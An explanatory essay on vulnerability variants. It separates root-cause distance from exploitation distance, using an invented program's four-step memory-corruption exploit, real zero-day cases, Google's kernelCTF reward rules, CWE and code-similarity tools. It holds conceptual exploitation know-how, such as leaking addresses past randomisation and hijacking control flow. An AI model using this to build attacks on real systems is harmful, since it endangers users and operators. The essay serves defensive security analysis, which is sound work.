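# Root-cause distance and exploitation distance in vulnerability variants

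## What are a root cause, an exploit and a variant?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider break a program's security, for instance by reading private files or running their own code. Programmers repeat old mistakes, copy faulty code and only partly fix errors, so a newly found vulnerability often resembles one that is already public. The resemblance can lie in the programming error, in the way an attacker exploits it, or in both. Analysts record the two separately. For example, the form that Stone (2020) published for Project Zero, Google's team that researches previously unknown vulnerabilities, has one entry for the class of bug and another for the exploit method and whether that method is already known. The distinction also matters for the risk from AI models, which depends partly on whether a model adapts a known attack or devises a new one. In *ExploitGym*, Wang,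 Schiller and colleagues (2026) found that leading models can turn a fair number of real vulnerabilities into working attacks.

### From an error to a breach

Postcard is an invented program that runs on a server and lets strangers post, view and edit greeting cards. Each card starts with a number for the length of the sender's name in characters, followed by the name. Postcard reserves room for 32 characters, then copies in that number of characters. Its programmer forgot to check that the number was no more than 32. That missing check is the *root cause*, the error in code or design that makes the vulnerability possible.

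If somebody sends a name of 100 characters, the first 32 fill the space and the other 68 overwrite whatever lies next in memory. Postcard will most likely crash. Such an input is a *trigger* (also called a "proof of concept" or "proof of vulnerability"). It demonstrates the error but gains the attacker very little, perhaps an interruption of the service. An *exploit* turns the vulnerability into a security breach. Wang and colleagues built their test on the wide gap between the two. They give the AI agent a trigger, and it succeeds only if it obtains a secret that nobody can reach without running unauthorised code.

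In Postcard, getting from the trigger to the breach takes four steps. The spilled characters land on the next card's record, which holds the length of that card's text, followed by the text's address (the number of its place in memory; programmers call a stored address a pointer). An attacker who chooses the 68 characters therefore controls what the record contains. This is the first *primitive*, a limited, repeatable power gained from a vulnerability. This one reaches only the neighbouring record.

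In the second step, the attacker uses this primitive to gain a stronger one, the ability to read and write at any chosen address. Postcard's "view" and "edit" commands use the text's address from the record without checking it, so if the record points somewhere else in memory, "view" displays what is there and "edit" overwrites it. This step works with any bug that gives control over such a record, not just the missing length check, so it is an *exploitation technique*, a reusable method for turning one primitive into a stronger one or for getting past a defence.

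The operating system puts the parts of Postcard at random positions each time the program starts, so the attacker does not know which addresses to choose. This address randomisation is a *mitigation*, a defence that makes exploitation harder without removing the bug. The third step gets round it by using the other half of the record, the stored length. If the attacker raises the length and leaves the address alone, "view" displays the card's text and then whatever lies behind it, including some of Postcard's own pointers, which reveal the layout. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a 2013 survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, lists attacks on Firefox and Internet Explorer that revealed addresses by overwriting a string's length and then reading the string.

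The fourth step is the breach. The attacker, who now knows the layout, edits a pointer that determines which code Postcard runs next. Postcard then runs the code the attacker chose, with all the permissions the server gave it. The attacker chooses from code already in memory because modern processors can refuse to execute memory that holds data.

Azad (2020), writing about attacks on the iPhone's operating system, divides such a sequence into two parts. The "exploit strategy" is the part specific to the vulnerability, and it ends in a useful general primitive. The "exploit flow" is the series of techniques that leads from that primitive to the goal. In Postcard, the spill onto the record is the strategy and the rest is the flow. Azad adds that the boundary between the two is subjective. Two analysts may therefore agree on every step of an exploit but disagree on how much of it is specific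 to the bug.

### Memory errors and the defences against them

Postcard has an *out-of-bounds access*, in which the program reads or writes beyond the end of the memory it set aside. Szekeres and colleagues call this a spatial error. They contrast it with a temporal error, the *use-after-free*, in which a program gives back a piece of memory but keeps a pointer to it, then uses the pointer after the memory has been reused for something else. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert add type errors in *SoK*, a 2026 survey of the same genre. In a *type confusion*, the program treats one kind of object as another, such as the colour values of a picture as an address.

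These names describe what goes wrong in memory, but the root cause can be an earlier mistake. The standard example is V8, the engine that runs web pages' JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. V8's developers report that 60% of the Chrome exploits caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with a V8 vulnerability, and that these vulnerabilities were rarely plain memory errors. Typically the engine analyzes a program incorrectly. For example, it may omit a length check because its analysis wrongly rules out a list shrinking in the meantime, which leads to an out-of-bounds write. Two crashes with the same label may therefore have unrelated root causes.

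Besides address randomisation, studies of exploitation often discuss two other mitigations. One is the *stack canary*, which protects the stack, the region where a program keeps short-lived data and return addresses. A return address is the location where the program continues when a function ends. The canary is a secret value between the data and the return address. A spill that reaches the return address overwrites the canary first, and the program detects the change before using the address. An attacker who can write directly to the return address, without overwriting the canary, avoids detection. A canary would not have helped Postcard either, because Postcard keeps its cards in the heap, the region for longer-lived data.

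According to V8's documentation, the *V8 sandbox* is designed on the more pessimistic assumption that an attacker can already change any memory inside it, because typical V8 bugs allow this. It tries to protect the rest of the process. The sandbox replaces addresses inside V8's heap with distances from the start of the sandbox, or with entry numbers in a table outside it. A corrupted record can then lead only to places inside the sandbox or to entries in the table. In Postcard, the second step of the exploit would still work, but it could reach only addresses among the cards. To reach the rest of the process, the attacker would need a second vulnerability, in the sandbox itself.

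Jacobs and colleagues draw exploitation as a graph. Each point is a capability an attacker may have, each line is an action that leads from one capability to another, and a defence blocks certain lines. Out-of-bounds access, use-after-free and type confusion start at different points but soon reach the same one, unauthorised access to memory, and largely share the routes from there. Unrelated errors can therefore lead into the same exploit flow. When a new defence blocks a line, even an attacker with a familiar error may have to look for a route that no earlier exploit took.

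### Seeds, variants and days

An *N-day* is a vulnerability that somebody has already disclosed or patched. A *zero-day* is one that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet patched. The definitions overlap when a flaw is public but a vendor has not yet patched it. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives an example. In July 2022, a researcher told Google's Android team about a flaw in a graphics driver made by the chip designer ARM. ARM released a fix in October, and Google found attackers using the flaw in November, but Android did not include the fix until April 2023. The flaw was an N-day for ARM once the fix was out, but until April it still worked as well as a zero-day against Android phones.

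A *seed* is the known vulnerability from which a search or comparison starts. A *variant* is a vulnerability that shares a seed's root cause or bug pattern. The seed is normally public, while the variant may well be a zero-day, and attackers use this. Google counted 17 variants of previously reported vulnerabilities among the 41 zero-days detected in real attacks in 2022.

The word "variant" covers three different situations, all of which appear in the cases Stone (2022) collected from the first half of that year.

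In the first, the same error is still there and an attacker reaches it by another path. Suppose Postcard's developers add the length check to the web form visitors use to send cards. Cards imported from a file skip the form and still overflow the same 32 places. Stone describes a flaw in Windows and another in Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, where the developers blocked the path that the known exploit took but did not fix the root cause.

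A fixed bug can also come back. Suppose Postcard's developers put the check in the right place, but three years later a colleague removes it while tidying up the copying code. Something similar happened in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. Its developers fixed a flaw in 2013 but undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022.

Finally, a variant can be the same mistake made elsewhere. Postcard's name field is now fixed, but its greeting field never had a check either. The repeated mistake can be close to the original or far from it. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) describes a Linux case where developers understood the error and fixed it in several file systems but missed one. *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers flaws that spread between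 projects through copied code and shared logic, and *The History Is the Detector* (2026) finds the same class of weakness in similar operations across different programming languages. Such repetition is common enough to search for with rules. An earlier study, described in *The History Is the Detector*, applied 135 rules to the Linux kernel and flagged 22,568 suspicious places. The researchers checked 400 of them by hand and confirmed 246 as vulnerabilities.

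Google calls a patch complete if it is both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch no longer allows any exploitation of the vulnerability, and a comprehensive one applies the fix everywhere it is needed. Roughly, an incorrect patch leaves the first kind of variant, and a patch that is not comprehensive leaves the kind found elsewhere. A bug can return even after a complete patch.

Published counts of variants mix the three, and they do not all define "variant" the same way. In *Squeezing Juicy Variant Bugs Out of Modern Browsers*, Zheng, Toffalini and colleagues found 32 variants among 252 reports of memory corruption in Chromium, or 13%, while Google reported 41%. Part of the gap must come from the choice of bugs, since Google studied bugs that attackers had used, and Zheng and colleagues studied bugs that had earned their finders a reward. But Zheng and colleagues also count a bug as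 a variant only if someone found it with the help of an earlier report. If a researcher found it independently and its similarity to an older bug emerged only later, they count it as "distinct". A comparison of root causes should classify bugs by their resemblance alone, regardless of how people found them.

### Two distances

*Root-cause distance* is how much the error behind a vulnerability differs from the error behind its seed. *Exploitation distance* is how much of a working exploit had to be changed or newly devised, relative to a set of known exploits and techniques that must be specified for the distance to have a value. Both distances come in degrees, but "near" and "far" are enough to show that all four combinations can occur. Here, the seed is the missing check on Postcard's name field, and the set consists of the exploit described above and its techniques.

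A variant can be near the original bug in both root cause and exploitation. For example, the greeting field lacks the same check, and the next card's record follows it as before, so the attacker only has to change a few lengths in the old exploit to make it work again. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, reports that one attacker used the same method on four similar bugs in Internet Explorer.

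*Near in root cause, far in exploitation.* In a new release, Postcard's developers move all the records to a separate part of memory. The greeting field still lacks its check and the spill happens as before, but it can now reach only the card's background colour and picture size. The seed's exploit fails at its first step, and it doesn't help an attacker work out how to turn a wrong picture size into a useful capability.

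A variant can be far from the original bug in root cause but near it in exploitation. Suppose all the length checks are in place, but when a visitor deletes a card, Postcard frees the memory that held the card's record and keeps using its pointer to that memory. This is a use-after-free, an error in an object's lifetime rather than in a length. An attacker who gets the text of a new card into the freed memory again controls a length and an address, and from that point the old exploit runs as written. Only the opening of the exploit, which Azad calls strategy, is different.

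This variant is far from the original in both root cause and exploitation. Postcard checks that a card belongs to the visitor and opens it a moment later. In between, a second request swaps the card for somebody else's. No memory is corrupted and there is no record to overwrite, so the old exploit doesn't help. But attackers have long exploited the gap between a check and the action that relies on it. If we count their methods among the known techniques, this variant becomes near in exploitation, even though neither Postcard nor the attack has changed.

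Defenders want the last combination. Stone (2022) says the goal is to force attackers to start from scratch after each discovery, with a new vulnerability and a new exploitation method. Google likewise lists the need for a new technique with every zero-day among the developments that would require more time, money and expertise from attackers. It is plausible that greater distances tend to mean more work for attackers, but neither distance measures difficulty. On a busy server, other visitors' cards keep landing between the overflowing name and the record it should hit, so the attacker may spend weeks on failed attempts and small adjustments while using only techniques from the original exploit. The card swap is not based on any technique in that exploit, yet it may take two well-timed requests.

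## Do root cause and exploitation method vary independently?

Root cause and exploitation method can vary separately in real software, much as they did in Postcard, but they are correlated. Researchers have exploited the same bug in several ways and used the same method on many bugs, so knowing one distance is not enough to determine the other. However, the root cause determines the first primitive, and an attacker who gets the same primitive from another bug in the same program can often reuse most of an old exploit.

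### Real cases for the four combinations

The four Internet Explorer vulnerabilities that one attacker exploited with the same method are near each other in both root cause and exploitation method. All four are in JScript, the browser's old script engine, which has a garbage collector that frees memory once a script no longer needs it. The collector needs a record of every variable that still refers to an object. In each vulnerability (CVE-2018-8653, CVE-2019-1367, CVE-2019-1429 and CVE-2020-0674), JScript left a variable out of that record while it ran a function from the web page. The collector then freed an object that the script could still reach, which is a use-after-free. The four differ in which variable JScript left out and which built-in operation called the function. Stone finds that some of the triggers differ by only a few lines. Microsoft's patch for CVE-2019-1367 did not stop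 the original trigger, so CVE-2019-1429 covers that gap as well as a new variant.

The exploits were as similar to each other as the bugs were. In *Exploits of a TAG analyst chasing in the wild*, a talk about Google's Threat Analysis Group, Lecigne describes three of them identically. Each has about 500 lines of code, uses an object that JScript frees during a callback, has to trigger the garbage collector, and then runs code already in memory. Lecigne gives no such description for CVE-2019-1429, but Stone includes it in the series and says the shared method made the attacker's work "plug and play".

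An older exploit in the same talk shows that the type of bug alone does not determine the exploitation method. In 2014, Lecigne caught an attack that, like the later ones, exploited a use-after-free and had to trigger a garbage collector. It was only 70 lines long and relied on a heap spray, which fills memory with copies of the attacker's data so that a stray pointer probably lands on one. The later exploits did not use a heap spray and were about seven times as long. Lecigne introduces them by remarking that mitigations were everywhere by then. The Internet Explorer attacker could reuse one exploit for over a year, probably because both the bug and the defences stayed much the same.

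Two Linux vulnerabilities repeated the pattern in 2026. Copy Fail is a logic error in the kernel's encryption code that lets an ordinary user alter the page cache, the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory. The user can gain full control of the machine by altering the cached copy of a privileged program, which leaves the file on disk intact. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Copy Fail and DirtyFrag*, DirtyFrag extends the same class of bug to the kernel's networking code and also lets an attacker write to the page cache. One of its two routes overwrites the same privileged program. A workaround for Copy Fail may not stop DirtyFrag, because DirtyFrag does not need the component that the workaround disables. But Elastic was able to write detection rules for both by targeting behaviour that the exploits share.

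Two exploits for the same bug have a root-cause distance of zero, but they can still differ considerably. kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers to break into Linux kernels on its servers, has three targets: a recent long-term version of the kernel, the version Google uses to run containers in its cloud, and a version with experimental mitigations. *One shot, Triple kill* (2023), a talk from the Korean university KAIST, describes the first submission to break all three with one vulnerability, an N-day. The targets differed in kernel version, build configuration and mitigations, and the researchers had to make exploits work for each. Some of this may have been routine adaptation, so the case is better evidence of extra work than of new techniques.

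CVE-2024-50264, another Linux bug, shows a clearer difference in method. A researcher at PT SWARM, a team at the security company Positive Technologies, came across the bug but put it aside, expecting it to be painful to exploit. Hyunwoo Kim and Wongi Lee then disclosed it and used it at kernelCTF. PT SWARM's *Kernel-hack-drill and a new approach to exploiting CVE-2024-50264 in the Linux kernel* recounts that when the researcher returned to the bug, Kim and Lee's strategy looked very complicated, so the researcher pursued other ideas on a different Linux system. It is fairly common for a vulnerability to have more than one exploit. In *SoK: Take a Deep Step into Linux Kernel Hardening Effectiveness*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 121 exploits published since 2015, which attack only 102 vulnerabilities.

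There is also good evidence that different bugs can be exploited by the same method. By February 2022, an earlier version of Google's programme had received nine submissions in three months, including five zero-days and two N-days. Vela (2022), in *Roses are red, Violets are blue*, reports that all of them used the kernel's message queues to leak information from kernel memory. These queues, which store messages that programs leave for each other, were a convenient tool for anyone who could already corrupt nearby memory, but the bugs themselves were elsewhere.

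Cross-cache attacks are another such tool. The kernel stores different kinds of objects in separate pools of memory called caches. If a bug makes the kernel free an object too early, this separation should limit the attacker to replacing it with something from the same cache. A cross-cache attack moves the freed memory to another cache, so that a more useful object can take the old one's place. Hu and colleagues assign 22 exploits to this technique, 19 of which can get past the defence meant to stop it. The technique starts from damage to the heap, which in their graph of kernel attacks can come from errors as different as an integer overflow, a miscounted reference and a race between two threads.

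Documented attacks that are far from their predecessors in both root cause and exploitation method are harder to find. The best candidate is CVE-2025-48543, a flaw in the Android Runtime, the system that runs the code of Android apps. The runtime rebuilt stored objects of a kind that should never exist on their own, which led to a use-after-free. Attackers who already controlled the Chrome process that displays web pages reached the flaw through a notification and ran code in a privileged system service. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, write that both the vulnerability class and the attack vector may be new to the public. The attack therefore looks far from public exploits in both respects, but part of its method was familiar to Google, which had already seen attackers take the same route out of Chrome with N-days of another type.

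That uncertainty will affect most candidates for this combination. Attackers rarely publish their methods, so an analyst who calls a method new usually knows only that it does not appear in the exploits available for comparison. Root causes are easier to compare because patches and bug reports leave a public record.

### What the counts of variants measure

Google's researchers have counted how many zero-days detected in real attacks were related to earlier bugs. Stone found that 6 of the 24 detected in 2020 (25%) were closely related to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. As of 15 June 2022, Stone found that at least 9 of that year's 18 were variants. Google counted 41 for all of 2022, of which 17 (41%) were variants. More than 20% of the 41 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021.

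These shares are based on small numbers, and they vary with the period covered and with judgements about individual cases. If the 18 zero-days from early 2022 are all among the year's 41, then at most 8 of the other 23 were variants, or 35%, against at least 50% in the first part of the year. Stone doubts that attackers ever exploited one of the six variants from 2020, a flaw in Firefox, because nobody had found a way to trigger it without shutting down the process. She kept it in the count because Mozilla had marked it as exploited. Without it, the share would be 5 of 23, or 22%. Another of the six, in Apple's font code, resembles a flaw in Microsoft's version of the same program. The two companies had developed their versions separately for more than 20 years, so it is debatable whether a more careful fix at Microsoft would have helped Apple.

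Google's latest yearly review, by Charrier and colleagues, covers 90 zero-days from 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Its main figures sort them by product, vendor, attacker and type of vulnerability. Memory corruption accounts for roughly 35%, and business software and equipment for 48%. These figures don't include how many of the 90 were variants of known bugs. The 41% from 2022 therefore can't be applied to 2025, especially as the targets have changed. Browsers, which supplied several of the variants in 2020 and 2022, made up less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025.

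The variant counts are based only on root causes. The fourth Internet Explorer exploit, whose author could reuse a finished method, counts as one variant, and a variant whose exploit someone had to rebuild from scratch would count the same. The 24 zero-days of 2022 that were not variants may have used new techniques or familiar ones. The finding that 41% of zero-days were variants is therefore not evidence that 41% were easy to exploit or that the other 59% required new methods.

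The counts also cover only attacks that somebody detected. Stone calls detection "the failure case for an attacker", and the attacks that stay hidden are unlikely to be a random sample. In the 2014 case, Lecigne caught the attack with a search rule built from features of earlier exploits, including the word "heapspray" in the code. Such a rule is good at finding new bugs exploited by old methods but may miss an attack that uses an unfamiliar method. If many defenders search this way, detected attacks will resemble earlier ones in exploitation method more than attacks in general do. Charrier and colleagues add that many routers and security appliances cannot run the software that would record an intrusion, and that attackers may have become better at hiding browser attacks, which would explain part of the decline in the browser counts.

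Google counts vulnerabilities individually, but an attacker often needs to use several in a row. Charrier and colleagues note that attacks with three or more vulnerabilities raised the total for mobile devices in 2025. Such an attack could combine a near-copy of an old browser bug with an entirely new way to escape the browser. Google's count would list these as separate entries, neither of which would show how much of the whole attack was new.

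### Separate records and separate rewards

Security teams already treat the two kinds of novelty separately. Stone's template for analysing a zero-day has separate entries for bug class and exploit method, as well as entries for earlier related bugs and variants found during the analysis. A completed template would therefore place a case on both axes, at least roughly. But coverage is limited, since Stone published eight completed analyses when she introduced the template, while Google's list for 2019 had 20 zero-days.

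In her review of early 2022, Stone also lists variant analysis and exploit technique analysis as separate jobs. In variant analysis, analysts look for the same mistake elsewhere, while in exploit technique analysis they work out what primitive the attacker obtained and how the attacker used it. Stone observes that vendors normally patch the bug but less often block the technique. She adds that analysts would need access to more samples of real exploits to analyze techniques, which is one reason comparable statistics on exploitation are scarce.

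Google considered the vulnerability and the exploitation technique separately when setting rewards for Linux exploits. Under the November 2021 rules, announced in *Trick & Treat!* (Vela, 2021), an exploit for a patched vulnerability earned $31,337. The reward rose to $50,337 if the vulnerability was unpatched or the exploit used a new technique. Meeting both conditions did not raise it further.

Three months later, Google separated them, adding $20,000 to the base reward for an unpatched vulnerability and another $20,000 for a new technique. The technique bonus applied even to duplicates, meaning exploits for a vulnerability that somebody else had already exploited in the programme. The table leaves out a further $20,000 bonus for exploits that worked without a kernel feature containers usually block.

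| Submission | November 2021 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Patched bug, known technique | $31,337 | $31,337 |
| Unpatched bug, known technique | $50,337 | $51,337 |
| Patched bug, new technique | $50,337 | $51,337 |
| Unpatched bug, new technique | $50,337 | $71,337 |
| Duplicate bug, new technique | $0 | $20,000 |

Vela also explained what Google would accept as a new technique. A researcher might find an unfamiliar kind of kernel object that turns a weak primitive into a strong one, bypass a common mitigation, or make a whole class of vulnerabilities more reliable to exploit. Google wanted methods that other researchers could use with different heap bugs, so a trick that works for only one bug would presumably not qualify. Exploitation distance, as defined here, includes such tricks.

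In August 2022, Google also offered bonuses for defeating its experimental mitigations. SC Media's *Google ups Linux kernel vulnerability bounties* reports that the mitigations defended against cross-cache attacks and several other general methods, including corrupting the kernel's lists of free memory. Google was therefore testing defences against exploitation techniques, whatever bug an attacker started from.

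kernelCTF, which took over this part of the programme in 2023, has the most explicit rules. To decide whether two submissions concern the same vulnerability, Google looks at the patch. If one patch fixes several vulnerabilities, Google assumes that they share a root cause and treats later submissions for the same target as duplicates. The category for new techniques is exempt. A researcher can enter a technique at any time and demonstrate it on a vulnerability that others have already exploited in the same environment. The ordinary rewards also allow some repetition, because Google applies the duplicate rule to each target separately. Somebody can still earn a reward for breaking the version with experimental mitigations after somebody else has used the same bug on the long-term version.

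Researchers describe the vulnerability in one document, the exploit in another and any new technique in a third. In the exploit document, they have to distinguish the code that triggers the bug from the code that exploits it, and list each conversion of one primitive into another as a separate step. An analyst would need nearly the same information to compare two exploits.

The published text of these rules is probably some years old, as it lists Linux 6.1 as the current long-term version and announces a move to 6.6. At least some of the amounts still seem to apply. gHale (2026), in *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges*, reports that Google paid researchers at Seoul National University $92,337 for Bad Epoll, a Linux vulnerability they had exploited. The old rules give exactly that sum for a zero-day that breaks the long-term version, with all the bonuses for that target ($71,337), and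 also breaks the cloud version ($21,000). If Google calculated the reward this way, it paid for a new bug and a reliable exploit, but nothing for a new technique. The match does not confirm that the rules for new techniques are unchanged.

Google similarly pays for bugs and exploits separately in Chrome. According to SecurityWeek, its v8CTF contest pays $10,000 for a working exploit of the V8 engine, on top of any reward for reporting the bug. Researchers can also enter exploits for V8 bugs that are already known. In 2026, after a surge in AI-driven submissions, Google began to phase out Chrome's bonuses for demonstrating arbitrary memory reads and writes or remote code execution. But SecurityWeek reports that it still offers up to $250,000 for bypassing MiraclePtr, a Chrome defence against use-after-free bugs.

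The rules of these programmes show that a technique can be new when the bug is old, but they do not measure root-cause distance. The programmes reward a bug for being undisclosed or unpatched, even if it closely resembles earlier bugs. If Postcard were part of kernelCTF, the missing check on the greeting field would count as a new vulnerability as long as nobody had reported it and its fix came in a separate patch. Its finder could collect the full zero-day bonus for a near-copy of the name-field bug.

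### Why the distances are correlated

A small root-cause distance makes a small exploitation distance more likely, because an exploit starts from what the bug lets an attacker do. The old Postcard exploit carried over to the greeting field because the overflow there reached the same record. A bug that only let an attacker read a card would require a different first step and perhaps a different goal.

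Several of Stone's cases from 2020 fit this account. In one, attackers exploited a flaw in a Windows printing component that let them choose what the program copied and where. A year later they did the same with a different type of message that reached the same kind of copying operation. Both bugs gave attackers the same primitive, and Stone calls the later one a trivial variant. Microsoft's next patch changed how an attacker had to specify the addresses but did not fix the underlying error.

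An incomplete fix in V8 is an even stronger example. The original flaw came from a wrong assumption about loops that count with infinite numbers. A single line could trigger it but caused no visible crash, and Stone describes getting from there to a working exploit as quite a long process. The first patch blocked one way of breaking the assumption and missed another. Most of the difficulty was in building the first exploit, and an attacker would have had to change only a couple of lines in the trigger to make the entire exploit work again.

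The type of error also determines which defences matter. In kernelCTF, for example, researchers can claim the reward for the experimental mitigations only if their exploit clearly bypasses them. If a mitigation protects against use-after-free bugs, an exploit based on a buffer overflow does not qualify, because it did not have to bypass the mitigation. Two bugs in the same program can therefore require different amounts of new exploitation work if a recent mitigation covers only one type.

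A bug's location can also link the two distances. In the year before kernelCTF began, 60% of the submissions to Google's programme exploited io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that speeds up input and output. All the submissions that bypassed Google's mitigations used io_uring vulnerabilities. Google says it restricted the use of io_uring because it had severe vulnerabilities and provided strong exploitation primitives. A researcher who found another bug there would have had recent related bugs and useful primitives to work from. But money and fashion may have contributed to the pattern, since Google had already paid out about $1 million for io_uring exploits, which gave researchers good reason to return to it.

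The correlation is probably weaker for bugs with very different root causes, because exploits for unrelated errors soon converge on the same steps, as in Jacobs and colleagues' graph. Hu and colleagues trace an exploit for CVE-2021-22555 that starts with a write past the end of a heap buffer. The attacker uses this write to create a use-after-free, leaks addresses to get round address randomisation, and then takes control of which code the kernel runs. Once the use-after-free exists, attackers can apply much of what they know about such bugs, even though the original mistake had nothing to do with an object's lifetime. A different root cause is therefore a poor reason to expect a different exploit, although a similar root cause is a fairly good reason to expect a similar one if the program and its defences have not changed much.

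The strength of the correlation is unknown, and attacks in the wild would probably exaggerate it. An attacker with a working exploit has an incentive to look for variants that fit it and ignore those that need a new one. This may explain some of the uniformity in the Internet Explorer series. Hu and colleagues' collection avoids this bias but has a different one, because it contains only exploits that researchers chose to publish, and rewards influence what researchers attempt. Tests that assign the bug in advance, as Wang and colleagues do with AI models, remove the attacker's choice of target, although someone still has to choose which bugs to include.

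## How can the distance between two root causes be graded?

There seems to be no standard measure of root-cause distance, but security teams and researchers have several tests for whether two bugs are the same or similar. They designed these tests for other purposes, such as allocating rewards or finding copied code. Depending on the test, the evidence is patches, crashes, catalogue entries, chains of events or the code itself. Most tests give only a yes or no, but they make mistakes in different cases, so a grader can use one to check another.

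### Patches and crashes

The quickest test is whether one patch fixes both bugs. If it does, they count as one, as kernelCTF does with duplicates. This rule is hard to dispute because nobody has to agree on what the error was. But a patch also reflects how developers divided up their work. Semgrep's *Finding More Zero Days Through Variant Analysis* gives an example from Expat, a library that reads XML files. One patch fixed six integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. Each overflow has its own CVE number, which identifies a publicly listed vulnerability. Two earlier patches had fixed similar overflows. The same-patch rule counts the six newer overflows as one bug and treats the older ones as different bugs. Yet Semgrep suggests, as an exercise, finding all six with a search rule written for one of the older ones.

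Incomplete patches cause the opposite error. One of the JScript mistakes, for example, ended up with two patches and two CVE numbers.

A tester can also run a trigger on the software before and after the patch. If only the older version crashes, the patch probably covers the error behind the trigger. The tester doesn't need to understand the code, but the result depends on which versions they choose and what they count as a crash. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) is a benchmark with 344 reproducible bugs in V8, Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. It grades triggers with three software images and accepts valid ones that simpler graders reject.

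Crashes are less reliable evidence of a shared cause. Fuzzers, which run a program on many generated inputs, often produce many crashes from one error. The simplest way to group these crashes is by where the program stopped. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, cite five V8 reports from 2025 as examples of bugs with similar root causes that arrive close together. In all five, V8 failed one of its internal checks. Four reports name the same source file and the fifth names another, so grouping by file would separate it from the rest. Grouping by location can also combine unrelated errors, because they can damage the same piece of memory and stop the program at the same line.

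Analysts can get closer to the cause by comparing inputs that crash the program with nearly identical inputs that do not, and looking for a condition that holds only in the crashing runs. That condition may still be an early consequence of the error rather than the error itself.

### Catalogues and causal chains

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of more than 900 types of weakness, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Its entries form a tree with four levels of detail: pillar, class, base and variant. (A CWE "variant" is a very specific type of weakness, not a relative of a seed.) MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* tells analysts to map a vulnerability to a base or variant entry if an accurate one exists. Each entry is labelled as allowed, discouraged or prohibited for this mapping.

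Two vulnerabilities are treated as alike if they have the same entry in a weakness catalogue. An analyst could also count the steps from each entry up to their nearest common parent, but the result would depend on how the catalogue is arranged. MITRE, for example, sorts the same weaknesses under 10 pillars for research and into 22 categories for studying trends.

A shared entry is weak evidence of a shared mistake, because entries don't specify the vendor, product or programming language. Postcard's missing length check and one in a printer driver could have the same entry even at the most detailed level.

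Different entries are also weak evidence of different mistakes. MITRE observes that CVE descriptions often focus on what an attacker needs or gains, such as the ability to "execute malicious code", rather than on the weakness. But its own examples of proper weakness language include both "improper bounds check" and "stack-based buffer overflow". These can describe the same bug, the first by the mistake and the second by its result in memory, so two careful analysts could file it under different entries.

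Other entries are too vague to be very useful. CWE-20, improper input validation, fits a huge number of bugs. According to the catalogue's note, reproduced in a Hugging Face dataset, people commonly misuse it in reports that contain little information. MITRE concedes that the industry does not yet map root causes accurately at scale, and advises analysts to check their choice with a colleague who has slightly different skills. The data may improve, since CWE is becoming more integral to vulnerability disclosure, according to an interview in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026).

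NIST, the American standards agency, developed its Bugs Framework partly because of such problems. Inside Cybersecurity quotes NIST's complaint that CWE and CVE have no strict method for tracing a security failure to its root cause. In the Bugs Framework, an analyst describes a vulnerability as a chain of weaknesses. Each weakness has a cause, an operation and a consequence, which becomes the cause of the next weakness. In *BF Vulnerability Specification Model*, Bojanova reserves the word "bug" for the defective operation that starts the chain and calls the later causes "faults", where a sound operation receives bad data.

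Postcard's chain would have roughly two weaknesses. In the first, the cause is the missing code, the operation is checking the length, and the consequence is that a wrong length gets through. In the second, the cause is that wrong length, the operation is copying the name, and the consequence is a write beyond the 32 places. In a V8 bug where a faulty analysis removes a length check, the last weakness may look the same, but the chain starts earlier, with the analysis. An analyst who compares only the ends of the two chains would call the bugs alike and miss the programmers' different mistakes at the start.

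This makes the framework a better guide to root causes than a single label, but it describes root causes without measuring the distance between them. The analyst still has to decide how much each difference counts and know the whole chain, which a short public advisory rarely includes. The starting point may also be debatable, because Bojanova allows the first defect to be in the code or in the specification. If V8's designers wrongly assumed that a list could not shrink, one analyst might start with the assumption and another with the code that relies on it.

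### Similarity of code and data flow

Software can detect copied mistakes without anyone describing them. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2017), in *VUDDY*, collected 5,664 vulnerable functions from the history of security patches. Their tool replaces the names and data types in each function with placeholders, removes comments and spacing, and computes a short fingerprint of what remains. If V is the set of known vulnerable functions and α is this simplification, VUDDY reports a function f as vulnerable exactly when

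α(f) = α(g) for some g in V.

VUDDY can match two functions if a variable has been renamed, but not if a line has been inserted or reordered. Kim and colleagues chose this limit because a looser comparison could mistake repaired code for vulnerable code. Programmers often fix a vulnerability by inserting a single "if" statement, and they fixed one Linux flaw just by reordering statements. With the strict comparison, VUDDY flagged 133,812 functions in 25,253 projects.

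Such strict matching misses many copies because they differ in more than names. *VulCoCo* (2025) gives the example of a vulnerable function that reappeared in radare2, a program analysis tool, with different names, formatting and style. Existing tools missed it. VulCoCo first searches for broadly similar functions and then uses a language model to check whether the vulnerable logic is still there. *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024) describes another way to avoid reporting repaired code, which is to require that a function match the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

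None of these methods is reliable when two programmers make the same mistake independently. *Tracer* (Kang, Son and Heo, 2022) compares three programs that read images. Each one takes dimensions from a file, multiplies them and reserves memory for the result. If the product is too large, it wraps round to a small number, and the program reserves too little memory. The flaw in the image editor GIMP became public in 2009, and eight years later sam2p had the same flaw in nearly the same code. libXcursor, which loads mouse pointer images, also had the flaw, but in completely different code.

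Tracer follows data from an untrusted source, such as a file, to a sensitive operation, such as reserving memory, and counts the operations on the way. For GIMP and libXcursor, the counts are:

| Operation | GIMP | libXcursor |
|---|---|---|
| Read from file | 1 | 1 |
| Combine bits | 3 | 3 |
| Shift bits | 3 | 3 |
| Multiply | 2 | 2 |
| Add | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract | 1 | 0 |
| Divide | 1 | 0 |
| Reserve memory | 1 | 1 |

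Tracer treats each column as a vector and calculates the cosine similarity of the two:

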